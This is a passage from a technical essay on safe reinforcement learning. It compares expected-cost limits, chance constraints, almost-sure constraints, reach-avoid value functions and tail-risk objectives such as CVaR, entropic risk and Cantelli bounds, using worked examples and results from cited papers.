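A limit on expected harm also lets an agent trade mild harm for severe harm. Suppose the limit is 1. One policy causes harm of 1 in every run. Another causes no harm in 999 runs out of 1,000 and harm of 1,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected harm of 1, so both satisfy the limit, and the agent will choose whichever earns more reward. If 1 stands for a scratched floor and 1,000 for a crushed hand, few people would be indifferent between the two policies.

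Any finite value for a crushed hand sets a rate at which scratches and crushed hands are interchangeable, so replacing 1,000 with a more suitable value would change only that rate. In the two-mode machine, the cost function ignores severity, counting a catastrophe as 1 whether the machine merely stops or also injures somebody.

The limit restricts severe harm to some extent. When costs cannot be negative, a limit of d on expected cost means that the probability of a cost of x or more is at most d/x. A limit of 1 therefore allows a cost of 1,000 in at most one run in a thousand, and the second policy reaches that maximum.

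In practice the agent may go further, because rare costs are hard to estimate. A batch of 100 runs of the second policy has a 90% chance of containing no accident. The estimated cost is then zero, and a primal-dual algorithm lowers the penalty on harm. When a batch does contain an accident, the estimate jumps to at least 10 and the penalty rises sharply. Common test tasks seldom reveal this problem. In the tasks that Belouadah and colleagues used, simulated robots incur costs for moving too fast or entering unsafe zones, and the limit is 25 units per episode. These costs are small and frequent, so their average is easy to estimate.

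Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that limits on expectations concern the "averaged" performance of safety, and that stricter formulations usually achieve more safety but less reward. They say the expected-cost limit is popular partly because cost adds up in the same way as reward, so existing algorithms and theory carry over. This is a good reason for researchers to start with that limit, but it is not evidence that the people at risk would choose an average.

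An average is the right measure for some kinds of harm that accumulate in one place, where no single run is ruinous. Kushwaha and colleagues give total resource consumption as a natural example. A delivery company that buys fuel for thousands of trips cares about the total, and a trip that uses less fuel can offset one that uses too much. The same holds for wear on a motor, or for a worker's exposure to a mildly toxic substance, if the same worker is present on every run and the harm is proportional to the total dose.

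Even some resources do not fit this description. In one problem that Chen and colleagues study, arriving customers have to be assigned to pools that each have a fixed number of servers. Serving only nine customers yesterday does not allow a pool of ten servers to serve eleven today. The capacity limit applies at every moment, but Chen and colleagues replace it with a limit on the average because the exact problem is too large to solve. They then have to modify the resulting policy to respect the real capacity, and the modified policy performs well.

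A designer can also use both kinds of measure, since the framework allows several limits. The designer can limit average fuel use and wear, and give the catastrophe its own cost function, which counts 1 per failure, with a much tighter limit. The number of scratches then doesn't affect how many crushed hands the agent is allowed to cause. If failure can happen only once per run and the cost is not discounted, the limit on the catastrophe is a limit on the probability of failure.

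## Limits on the probability of catastrophe

A robot that wanders into a forbidden zone can leave and enter again many times in one run, so its expected number of violations can be much higher than its probability of having any. An owner who cares about the probability can limit it directly with a chance constraint,

P(the run contains an unsafe state) ≤ δ,

where the designer lists the unsafe states and picks the probability δ.

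This limit covers the run as a whole. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with a weaker requirement, under which each moment taken separately must be safe with probability 1 − δ. Suppose a robot crosses the forbidden zone once per run, at a random moment among 1,000 steps. At any given moment, the chance that it is there is 0.1%, which is within a 1% limit, yet every run contains a violation. A limit on the risk of the next step alone is also weak. Fast mode would meet a 1% limit of that kind at every step but still have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

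An almost-sure constraint is stricter because it must hold with probability one. It can apply to the total cost of a run or to the cost at every step. For example, a speed limit that a car must never exceed is a constraint on every step.

### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues sort common constraints into seven formulations. In the table, c_h is the cost at step h, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs, which can differ from the one for rewards.

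| What the designer limits | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γ_c^h c_h] ≤ d |
| Expected number of unsafe visits | E[Σ γ_c^h × (1 if s_h is unsafe, otherwise 0)] ≤ d |
| Chance of any unsafe visit | P(some s_h is unsafe) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_h] ≤ d_h for every h |
| Total cost in every run | P(Σ γ_c^h c_h ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost at each step in every run, fixed limit | P(c_h ≤ d) = 1 for every h |
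| Cost at each step in every run, changing limit | P(c_h ≤ d_h) = 1 for every h |

Some of these constraints are special cases of others. Limiting expected visits to unsafe states is the same as limiting expected total cost when the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and a fixed limit is a special case of a limit that can change. If the total cost is at most 5 in every run, its average is also at most 5, but the converse does not hold. But when the limit is zero, the average and almost-sure constraints are equivalent, because costs cannot be negative and so the average can be zero only if the total cost is zero with probability 1.

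A limit on a total can be converted into a series of limits on single steps if the agent subtracts what it has already used. Wachi and colleagues therefore consider two formulations the most general. A limit on the expected cost at each step covers both constraints on expected totals, and a changing limit on each step of every run covers the other two almost-sure constraints. They consider limits on single steps easier to handle in theory and in practice. However, a designer can't write down the converted limits beforehand, because they depend on what has happened so far in the run for an almost-sure total, and on the policy itself for an expected total.

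The chance constraint does not translate exactly into any of the other constraints. Wachi and colleagues offer a stricter substitute, a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

### Why limiting visits limits the probability

The proof that the substitute works takes two lines:

P(s₁ or s₂ or … or s_H is unsafe) ≤ P(s₁ is unsafe) + P(s₂ is unsafe) + … + P(s_H is unsafe)

= E[number of unsafe visits].

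The first line is the union bound, or Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. The second line holds because each visit adds 1 to the count, so it contributes its probability to the expected count. If the expected number of visits is at most δ, so is the chance of at least one visit. The proof needs undiscounted costs, since discounting would shrink the count but not the probability.

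The bound is close when unsafe visits are rare and independent. With a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the sum of the risks is 10% and the true probability of any unsafe visit is 9.5%. The bound becomes loose when one visit leads to many more. Suppose the owner of the two-mode machine still accepts a 10% chance of failure within 1,000 steps, but counts every step that the machine spends in the failed state. A single fast step at the start has a 0.1% chance of causing about 1,000 failed steps, so it adds about one expected visit, ten times the limit of 0.1. The machine can stay under the limit with at most 13 fast steps, all at the end of the run, when few steps remain to be counted after a failure. Those 13 steps carry a total failure risk of 1.3%. Under the chance constraint, the machine could run fast for 105 steps.

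The same problem arises in the theory of Paternain and colleagues, who replace the chance constraint with a limit on average safety over time. To guarantee that some policy meets the tightened limit, they assume that there is a policy that is safe with probability 1 − δ/(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of time steps. Requiring 90% safety over 1,000 steps would then take a policy that achieves 99.99%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, uses the same allowance of δ/(T + 1) per step. Each unsafe step adds 1 minus that allowance to a total, each safe step subtracts the allowance, and the total must not exceed zero.

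This strictness is unnecessary if the agent can remember whether it has already failed. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a flag to the state that is 1 as long as the run has stayed safe and drops to 0 at the first violation. The cost at each step is the size of the drop, so a run's total cost is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then exactly the probability of a violation. The chance constraint becomes a limit on expected cost, so an algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier can solve the problem.

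This construction also works for runs that never end. The total risk stays below δ only if the chance of a first violation shrinks fast enough over time. The machine that runs fast for 105 steps and carefully afterwards stays within a 10% limit forever, whereas one that takes a fast step every thousand steps is certain to fail eventually. Cordiano and colleagues show that such a limit can be met even with random disturbances of unlimited size, if a controller can bring the system to rest and the disturbances fade as it settles.

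### Spending the permitted failures

A chance constraint, like a limit on expected harm, gives the agent no reason to reduce the risk further once it meets the limit, and can even make deliberate failure optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two actions. One uses no energy and always ends in an unsafe state. The other uses one unit of energy and ends safely half the time. If the designer requires a 25% chance of safety and wants to minimise energy use, the best policy is to choose each action with equal probability. The agent then chooses certain failure in half its runs. Choosing the second action every time would double the chance of safety, and a safe run would still use one unit.

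A simulated robot behaved the same way when it had to reach a target with a probability of 60% while moving as little as possible. Running into an obstacle and failing to arrive both counted as unsafe. In a layout with a narrow slit through the obstacle, the robot used only 0.68 units of movement on average in its unsafe runs, because it mostly stayed near its starting point. In its successful runs, it took the long way round and used 16.2.

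Schmid and colleagues' alternative objective counts only the energy used in successful runs. Under this objective, the robot went through the slit, which cut its movement in successful runs to 14.3 units, and its failures were accidents along the way. The researchers consider this behaviour more sensible, and for an airline it surely is, since fuel saved by a crash has no value. But the robot's new policy replaces runs in which it stands still with runs in which it hits something. Both count as one failure, so the constraint treats them the same. It also does not restrict what the agent does later in a run that has already failed.

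In fast mode, the agent has no incentive to fail, because a failed machine earns nothing. The incentive arises when failure saves money or effort, as in the four-state example of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, where entering the unsafe state ended a run of negative rewards sooner.

### A running record of the allowance

An almost-sure limit on total cost requires a run to stay within the limit with probability 1, so a policy with a low average cost can still violate it. A limit of 1 permits the policy that scratches a floor in every run but rules out the one that crushes a hand in one run out of a thousand.

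To obey such a limit, the agent has to know how much of it is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this number to the state. With undiscounted costs, which they used in all their experiments with the method, the record z starts at the limit d and follows the rule

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

Harm at each step cannot be negative, so once the total exceeds the limit d, it stays above it. Keeping the total within d is therefore the same as keeping the remaining allowance, z, at zero or above at every step. This means that no step may add more harm than the allowance that remains. If the limit is 3 and the agent has caused harm of 2, the next step may add at most 1.

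Sootla and colleagues then change the reward so that the agent receives its ordinary reward while z is zero or more and an infinite penalty once z is negative. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state, and any policy that avoids the infinite penalty meets the limit with probability one. The best action now depends on both z and the original state, because an agent with most of its allowance left can take a route that an agent with none left cannot.

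Computers can't learn from infinite penalties, so the practical version uses a finite number n, and its solution only approximates the almost-sure one. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the limit. Raising it to 10,000 or more produced new violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems much like those that very large penalties generally cause. When they left z out of the state on the same task, the agent caused far less harm than the limit allowed and performed much worse, presumably because it could not tell when it had unused allowance.

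The record starts at the limit, so an owner can change the limit after training. Sootla and colleagues trained a single policy on random limits between 5 and 100, then set the limit they wanted.

They describe several of the resulting policies as safe with probability one, but their tests don't establish this. They trained each policy from five random starting points and tested each result on 100 runs. Even if none of these 500 runs had a violation, that would rule out only violation rates above about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

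For the two-mode machine, a catastrophe has a cost of 1, so an almost-sure limit below 1 forbids fast mode altogether, and a limit of 1 or more permits it without restriction. Because the limit is on the amount of harm, it cannot express a requirement such as "at most a 10% chance of catastrophe".

### States that can no longer avoid failure

An agent can have some of its allowance left and already be certain to exceed it, like a car that is too close to a wall to stop in time. A constraint that forbids only the crash permits the car to get that close. The agent therefore has to stay inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid failure.

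Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find a set of this kind with a value function. Their method asks from which states an agent can reach a target without failing on the way. It needs two functions of the state: g(s), which is positive in failure states and nowhere else, and l(s), which is zero or negative only in the target. For a system without randomness, the value function satisfies

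V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over actions of V(s′) } },

where s′ is the next state. The inner part is zero or negative if the agent is in the target already or can move to a state from which it can get there. The outer maximum overrules this if the present state is a failure. So V(s) ≤ 0 holds exactly where the agent can still succeed.

A car is heading for a wall. At each step the driver can brake, which lowers the speed by one metre per step, and the car then moves at its new speed. The car crashes if its distance to the wall reaches zero, and the target is to stop before then. Let g and l each be 1 or −1, and start with V = −1 for a stationary car that has not crashed and V = 1 for every other state.

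Applying the equation once sets V to −1 for all cars at speed 1, since braking stops them immediately. Applying it again does the same for cars at speed 2, provided the distance is at least 2, because braking moves the car one metre forward and slows it to speed 1. A third application adds speed 3, and so on.

| Speed | After one step of braking | Shortest distance from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
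| 1 | stationary, 0 metres further on | 1 |
| 2 | speed 1, 1 metre further on | 2 |
| 3 | speed 2, 2 metres further on | 4 |
| 4 | speed 3, 3 metres further on | 7 |

A car at speed 3 and a distance of 3 has g = −1 because it hasn't crashed yet, but V = 1 because it will crash. The agent stays safe by taking only actions that lead to a state with V ≤ 0, and it can maximise reward among those actions. For example, at speed 3 and a distance of 6 it must brake, since one more step at the same speed would leave it at a distance of 3.

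Dropping the target from the equation leaves V(s) = max{g(s), min over actions of V(s′)}, which identifies the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The two versions agree for the car, because only a stationary car is safe forever, but they can differ in other cases. A robot whose only route to its target crosses a forbidden zone can stay safe by not moving, but it cannot reach the target safely. A space probe that is bound to burn up may still be able to meet its target of sending its data first.

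Hsu and colleagues say that calculating such sets exactly becomes impractical beyond about five continuous state variables, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning, using a discounted version of the equation. Because a neural network's estimate of V can be wrong, they treat the learned policy as untrusted and check it against a model of the system while it runs.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids calculating the whole set. Its method trains a backup policy that steers the system back to a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. While the agent acts, a program simulates the backup policy from the current state and adjusts the agent's action when necessary to keep a safe return possible. In the car example, the backup policy is to brake, and the small region consists of the states in which the car is stationary. A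 poor backup policy makes the agent needlessly cautious but not unsafe, because the guarantee depends on the simulated return. The method handled a flying robot with ten state variables, but it requires known, deterministic dynamics.

When outcomes are random, it is less clear which states belong in the set. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) includes only states from which a policy can avoid failure even under the worst possible disturbance. This is a sensible precaution against wind gusts of limited strength. But for the two-mode machine, it would treat the 0.001 chance of catastrophe, or even a one-in-a-billion chance, as a certainty.

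### The case for zero tolerance

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the only sensible limit for catastrophic harm. They accept positive limits for things like battery use and wear, but say that no cost is acceptable when any cost means a collision with a person. In their view, a limit such as 25 units of cost per episode does not reflect what anybody wants, and researchers tune it for each task while presenting it as a safety requirement. When they gave existing algorithms a limit of 15 instead of zero, the agents on easier tasks became much less safe without earning much more reward.

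Wagner and colleagues require the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero. To use standard algorithms, they replace this with an expected cost of zero, which is equivalent because costs cannot be negative. But a limit of zero causes problems for those algorithms. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, falls only when cost is below the limit. Cost can't be below zero, so the penalty can rise during training but never fall. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible at that point, leaving the rest of the update free to improve reward. On the harder test tasks, no method, including theirs, came close to perfect safety.

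The argument against positive limits is convincing for the benchmarks it criticises, but less convincing as a general rule, because in many real problems every action carries some risk. Suppose the machine's careful mode fails with probability one in a million per step. Over 1,000 steps its risk is 0.1%, against 63% for fast mode, but a limit of zero rules out both. For this reason, Moldovan and Abbeel chose not to require certainty.

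A designer can fall back on the lowest achievable risk, and Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to it in finite problems. Reward then matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Suppose the machine had a third mode that earned 0.1 per step instead of 0.9 and failed with a probability of 0.9 in a million per step. The algorithm would choose this mode, giving up eight-ninths of the reward to lower the risk over 1,000 steps from 0.10% to 0.09%. Few owners would agree to that, and a chance constraint of, say, 0.2% would not require it.

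Sootla and colleagues defend almost-sure constraints with the example of landing a plane, where a success rate of 0.99 may not be enough. This is a good argument against accepting 0.99, but not against a chance constraint that permits one failure in a billion landings. Confirming that limit at the 95% level would take about three billion landings without a failure. No number of landings can confirm a failure probability of exactly zero, so that claim has to come from a model of the aircraft and depends on the model's accuracy.

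Like other strict limits, zero tolerance usually reduces reward. In the original two-mode machine the loss is small, with the return falling from 90.68 under the 10% limit to 90. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that almost-sure constraints can be too restrictive for some applications.

A policy that meets the requirement may still have failed many times during training. Wagner and colleagues require zero harm only from the finished policy and assume that training happens in simulation or a controlled environment, where accidents do no damage. Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training either.

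## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

A limit on the probability of catastrophe restricts how often bad runs happen, but not how bad they are. A designer can instead have the agent maximise a measure of return that gives bad returns more weight than the average does.

Several such numbers exist, and they can rank the options differently even in a simple choice. Suppose a gamble yields 100 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, and the alternative is a certain 95. The gamble's mean is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9, so an agent with the standard objective takes it.

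### Four measures and one gamble

The worst-case return is the lowest return X that has any chance of occurring:

W(X) = min{x : P(X = x) > 0}.

For the gamble this is −1,000. The measure does not depend on probabilities, so the score would be the same even if the loss happened once in a billion tries.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. Its definition builds on the value at risk, VaR_α(X), which is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least α. CVaR averages this over all levels up to α:

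CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du.

In the worst 1% of gambles, one in ten loses 1,000 and the other nine win 100, so the CVaR is −10. Over the worst 10% it is 89, and over the worst half it is 97.8. Over the worst fraction α, it is 100 − 1.1/α, provided α is at least 0.001. This equals 95 at α = 0.22, so an agent takes the gamble if it averages over more than the worst 22% and refuses it if it averages over less. A designer can't determine which fraction to use from the gamble alone.

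CVaR averages only the outcomes in the chosen worst fraction, so mild harm within that fraction can still offset severe harm. At α = 1%, for example, the gamble scores the same as one whose worst 1% of outcomes are all −10.

The entropic risk measure passes every return through an exponential function before averaging:

Ent_b(X) = −(1/b) × ln E[e^(−bX)].

The parameter b is positive, and a larger b gives low returns more weight. The measure approaches the mean return as b approaches zero, and the worst-case return as b approaches infinity. For small b, it is approximately the mean minus b/2 times the variance (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*).

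The gamble scores 98.0 at b = 0.001, 96.0 at b = 0.002 and −311 at b = 0.01. The approximation gives 92.9 at b = 0.01, so it is badly wrong when a rare loss is large. The entropic measure counts every outcome, but the choice it favours depends on the unit used for payoffs. If we multiply all the payoffs by ten and keep b at 0.002, an agent that took the gamble will now refuse it. b is also hard to choose because it has no everyday meaning.

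Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces b with a fraction α, as in CVaR:

EVaR_α(X) = max over b > 0 of { Ent_b(X) + (1/b) × ln α }.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that the entropic value at risk (EVaR) is the best lower bound on the value at risk that exponential averages can provide. EVaR is never higher than the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is never higher than the value at risk. EVaR depends on the distribution only through those exponential averages, which one large loss can dominate.

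| Worst fraction α | Value at risk | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | −10 | −723 |
| 10% | 100 | 89 | −375 |
| 50% | 100 | 97.8 | −82 |

In this table, the value at risk does not reflect the loss at all, and EVaR overstates it. The bound behind EVaR allows up to a 72% chance that the gamble returns zero or less, when the true chance is 0.1%. Marthe and colleagues note that such bounds are more accurate when extreme outcomes are very unlikely and returns vary smoothly, conditions that a rare catastrophe does not fit well.

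For the two-mode machine, the worst 10% of runs have an average return of about 38 in fast mode and 90 in careful mode. Fast mode has the higher CVaR only if α is above about 90%. Its average return over all runs is only 1 point higher, so leaving out the best tenth of runs is enough to make careful mode the better choice.

### Plans that change midway

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work one step at a time because the best action depends only on the current state and the value of the next state. This does not hold when the objective is the CVaR of the whole return.

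Suppose that at the start of a run, the agent receives 500 with probability 3/4 and the run ends. With probability 1/4 it receives nothing and must choose between the gamble and the sure 95. The agent maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of runs.

Before the run starts, the worst 10% of runs all lie within the unlucky quarter and make up 40% of it. Those runs average 100 − 1.1/0.4 = 97.25 if the agent plans to gamble and 95 if it plans to take the sure payment, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent is unlucky and recalculates then, the worst 10% of its remaining prospects average 89 with the gamble and 95 without it. It now prefers the sure payment, although it has learned nothing about the gamble.

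Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if solving it again later, after some chance events, leaves the original plan optimal. This problem fails that test. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − E[shortfall of X below η] / α }.

The number η works as a target, and the best target at the start is 100. The gamble falls short of it by 1.1 on average and the sure payment by 5, so the gamble is better. An agent that recalculates after bad luck lowers its target to 95, which the sure payment always meets.

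The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to keep η fixed from the start. The agent then minimises an expected shortfall, which is an ordinary problem once the state includes the reward collected so far and, with discounting, how much the next reward will count. The designer solves it for different values of η and picks the best solution. This method is exact, but the added variables are usually continuous, and Marthe and colleagues say the calculation is intractable for all but very simple problems.

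The entropic measure avoids most of this trouble. Since e^(−b(x + y)) = e^(−bx) × e^(−by), the reward already collected multiplies the score of every option by the same factor and cannot change their order. Without discounting, the agent can ignore its past and solve

V(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) − (1/b) × ln E[e^(−bV(s′))] }.

(With discounting, the formula needs a correction because the agent's risk aversion fades over time.) Among measures that transform the return, only the entropic ones, with the mean as a limiting case, allow this kind of recursion. Marthe and colleagues therefore have to trade ease of understanding against ease of computation. They compute the best entropic policy for every value of b and prove that this policy changes at only finitely many values. A designer can then search the resulting finite list for a policy with a good CVaR. In the gamble, the list has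 two policies: gambling, which is best when b is below about 0.0023, and taking the sure payment, which is best when b is above it. The result is only approximate, because a policy with the best CVaR may depend on past rewards and no policy on the list does.

Another way to get consistent plans is to apply the risk measure at every step instead of to the whole return:

V(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + γ × CVaR_α[V(s′)] }.

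In the example with the lucky start, this agent takes the sure payment and never later prefers a different plan. However, its plan has a CVaR over whole runs of 95, while another available plan has 97.25.

Caution can also build up from step to step. Suppose an agent faces two independent risks in a row, each a 10% chance of losing 100. The worst 10% of whole runs lose 110 on average, but a measure that takes the worst 10% at each step gives a loss of 200, as if both accidents were certain. In the two-mode machine, the same method is too optimistic. It multiplies the chance of catastrophe by ten, to 1% per step, and values fast mode at about 50, whereas the worst 10% of whole runs average 38. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes step-by-step CVaR as difficult to interpret and prone to excessive caution or optimism. An owner who asks for "the worst 10%" probably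 means runs, so the step-by-step measure seems a poor substitute unless consistency matters more than the exact level of risk.

### Learning from a few bad runs

Estimating the average of the worst runs takes a lot of data. The usual method for training a neural network on CVaR collects a batch of runs, keeps the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy to improve those. At α = 5%, it discards 95% of the runs, so learning from 100 runs requires collecting 2,000.

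Mead and colleagues describe two further problems. The agent never learns from its best runs, even when they went well because it did something clever. And if all the runs in the worst fraction are equally bad, as often happens early in training, they give the agent no signal about how to improve.

Their method, return capping, keeps every run but reduces any return above a cap C to C. The agent then maximises the ordinary average of the capped returns. They prove that this gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if C equals the value at risk of such a policy. The proof splits the runs into the worst fraction α and the rest:

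1. Capping cannot raise a return, so the worst fraction contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR.
2. No capped return exceeds C, so the rest contribute at most (1 − α) × C.
3. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both maxima at once. Any other policy that maximises the capped average must reach them too, and reaching the first one means that its CVaR is also the best possible.

For the gamble at α = 10%, the best choice is the sure payment, so C is 95. Capping lowers the gamble's average to 0.999 × 95 − 1 = 93.9, so the agent correctly refuses it.

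In practice nobody knows C beforehand, so after each update the algorithm moves the cap part of the way towards the current policy's value at risk, but never below a minimum that the designer sets. This can fail if the agent already gambles every time. Its value at risk is then 100, so the cap moves to 100, the gamble keeps its average of 98.9, and the agent never switches.

Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. In one maze, a short path to the goal led past a guard, who was present 20% of the time and imposed a penalty averaging 32. A longer path avoided the guard. With α = 5%, all six training runs with return capping found the long path. A CVaR version of a standard algorithm found it in two runs out of six, settled on the short path in one and never learned to reach the goal in the other three. The original CVaR method never learned to reach the goal. Six runs per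 method is a small sample, though the difference is large. The result also depended heavily on the minimum cap. With a high minimum, even one at the theoretically correct value, agents tended to settle on the short path before they discovered the long one.

Return capping stops an algorithm from wasting runs, but the algorithm still cannot learn from catastrophes that don't occur in those runs. If one run in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none.

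Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, try to fill this gap with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare, large events. Their method, which extends earlier work to neural networks, looks at all losses above a threshold u that lies well short of the target fraction. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed u. This is a family of curves with two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, that describes the far tail of many distributions. The average loss in the worst fraction α is then approximately

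u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with s = P(loss > u)/α.

Suppose 5% of losses exceed u and the target is the worst 0.1%, so s is 50. Then 50,000 simulated runs provide 2,500 losses for fitting the curve, only 50 of which are in the worst 0.1%. With σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2, losses above u exceed it by 12.5 on average, and the formula predicts an average excess of 87 for the worst 0.1%. The algorithm chooses u by a series of statistical tests and uses the ordinary CVaR estimate when no threshold gives an acceptable fit.

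Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on hedging. The agent has sold an option that obliges it to pay out if a share that starts at 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. It buys and sells the share each day to offset that risk. In the simulated market, the price occasionally jumps upwards. They trained two networks, with the same design and data, to minimise CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, one using the ordinary estimate and the other using the fitted curve.

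| Hedging loss | Ordinary estimate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths are those on which the option's payout was in the top 0.1%. The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the number of training paths between 50,000 and 400,000. They rightly warn against reading this advantage as an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, both methods reached about the same CVaR over the worst 0.1%, although the one using the fitted curve reached it sooner and more steadily. The benefit therefore appears on paths with extreme market moves, which are not necessarily the paths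 with the largest hedging losses.

The method also assumes that we can learn something about extreme losses from moderate ones. That is reasonable for share prices, since they jump by amounts of all sizes. But the gamble has no moderate losses, and we can't infer a possible loss of 1,000 from a thousand wins of 100. Similarly, a robot's record of scratching floors may be of little use in estimating the chance that it will crush someone's hand.

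### A network-security comparison

Training on CVaR can produce more catastrophes than ordinary training. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compared several methods in a simulator where five agents defend a computer network for 500 steps. An episode counted as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded 8, which represents an intrusion across many machines. The CVaR agent learned only from the worst 10% of episodes in each batch. The constrained agent used Lagrange multipliers and a hard stop to stay within three budgets.

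| Agent | Catastrophic episodes | Mean return | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 of 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 |
| CVaR training | 9 of 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 |
| Constrained training | 0 of 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 |
| No action at all | 0 of 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 |

The CVaR agent did worse than the ordinary one even on the measure it was meant to improve. Silva attributes this to the agent not yet having seen enough varied episodes for the reweighting to work, which fits the shortage of data described above. The comparison is rough, however, because each agent had only one training run, and the CVaR agent's was half as long. Another ordinary agent, with a different network and the same 100 episodes, had one catastrophe.

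These results also don't show that constraints prevent catastrophes. The three budgets limited how often the agents restored machines, changed the firewall or responded without evidence of an attack, but none limited catastrophes directly. The constrained agents restored machines about 16 times per episode, against 316 for the ordinary agents. A policy of doing nothing also had no catastrophes, and it earned a higher return. The constrained agents may therefore have avoided catastrophes more through inactivity than skill.

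The last two columns also show a weakness of CVaR. The constrained agent had no catastrophes but the lowest returns in its worst episodes, so it would rank last by CVaR. CVaR of the return reflects a catastrophe only to the extent that the reward does. A designer can avoid this problem by applying CVaR to a separate cost.

### A bound from the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the tail of the cost without estimating it directly. They want the probability that a run's total cost C exceeds a limit ℓ to be at most ε. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost:

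P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²), for any λ > 0.

Setting λ to ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 2% the square root is 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough. The inequality is stricter because it must hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

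The gamble is one of these. Its mean is 98.9 and its standard deviation is 34.8. Applied to low returns, Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of losing 1,000 at 0.1%, which is the true probability. It bounds the chance of a return of zero or less at 11%, although the true probability is still 0.1%. Any policy that meets the Cantelli limit also keeps the CVaR of cost within ℓ, and any policy that does this meets the original limit on probability. The CVaR limit rules out some acceptable policies, and the Cantelli limit rules out more.

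In exchange, the Cantelli estimate is less noisy than a CVaR estimate, because it uses the mean and variance of all the runs. At ε = 2%, a CVaR estimate depends on only 20 runs out of 1,000. As ε shrinks, the relative error of the CVaR estimate grows, while the Cantelli estimate's stays about the same. Tangri and Calliess built the bound into constrained policy optimisation and compared the result, Canary, with a CVaR version of the same algorithm and with an unconstrained one. They trained each method 30 times per task with ε = 2%.

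| Task and method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Training runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery limit: Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| CVaR version | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Unconstrained | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Reaching targets among hazards: Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| CVaR version | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Unconstrained | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Crossing an icy grid: Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
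| CVaR version | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| Unconstrained | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary was the safest method on every task, but it always earned less reward than the CVaR version. On the first two tasks, its policies did not quite satisfy the Cantelli inequality, but the true probability of exceeding the limit was still usually below 2% because the bound is so cautious. On the walking task, assuming a bell curve instead would have understated that probability by a factor of about two million.

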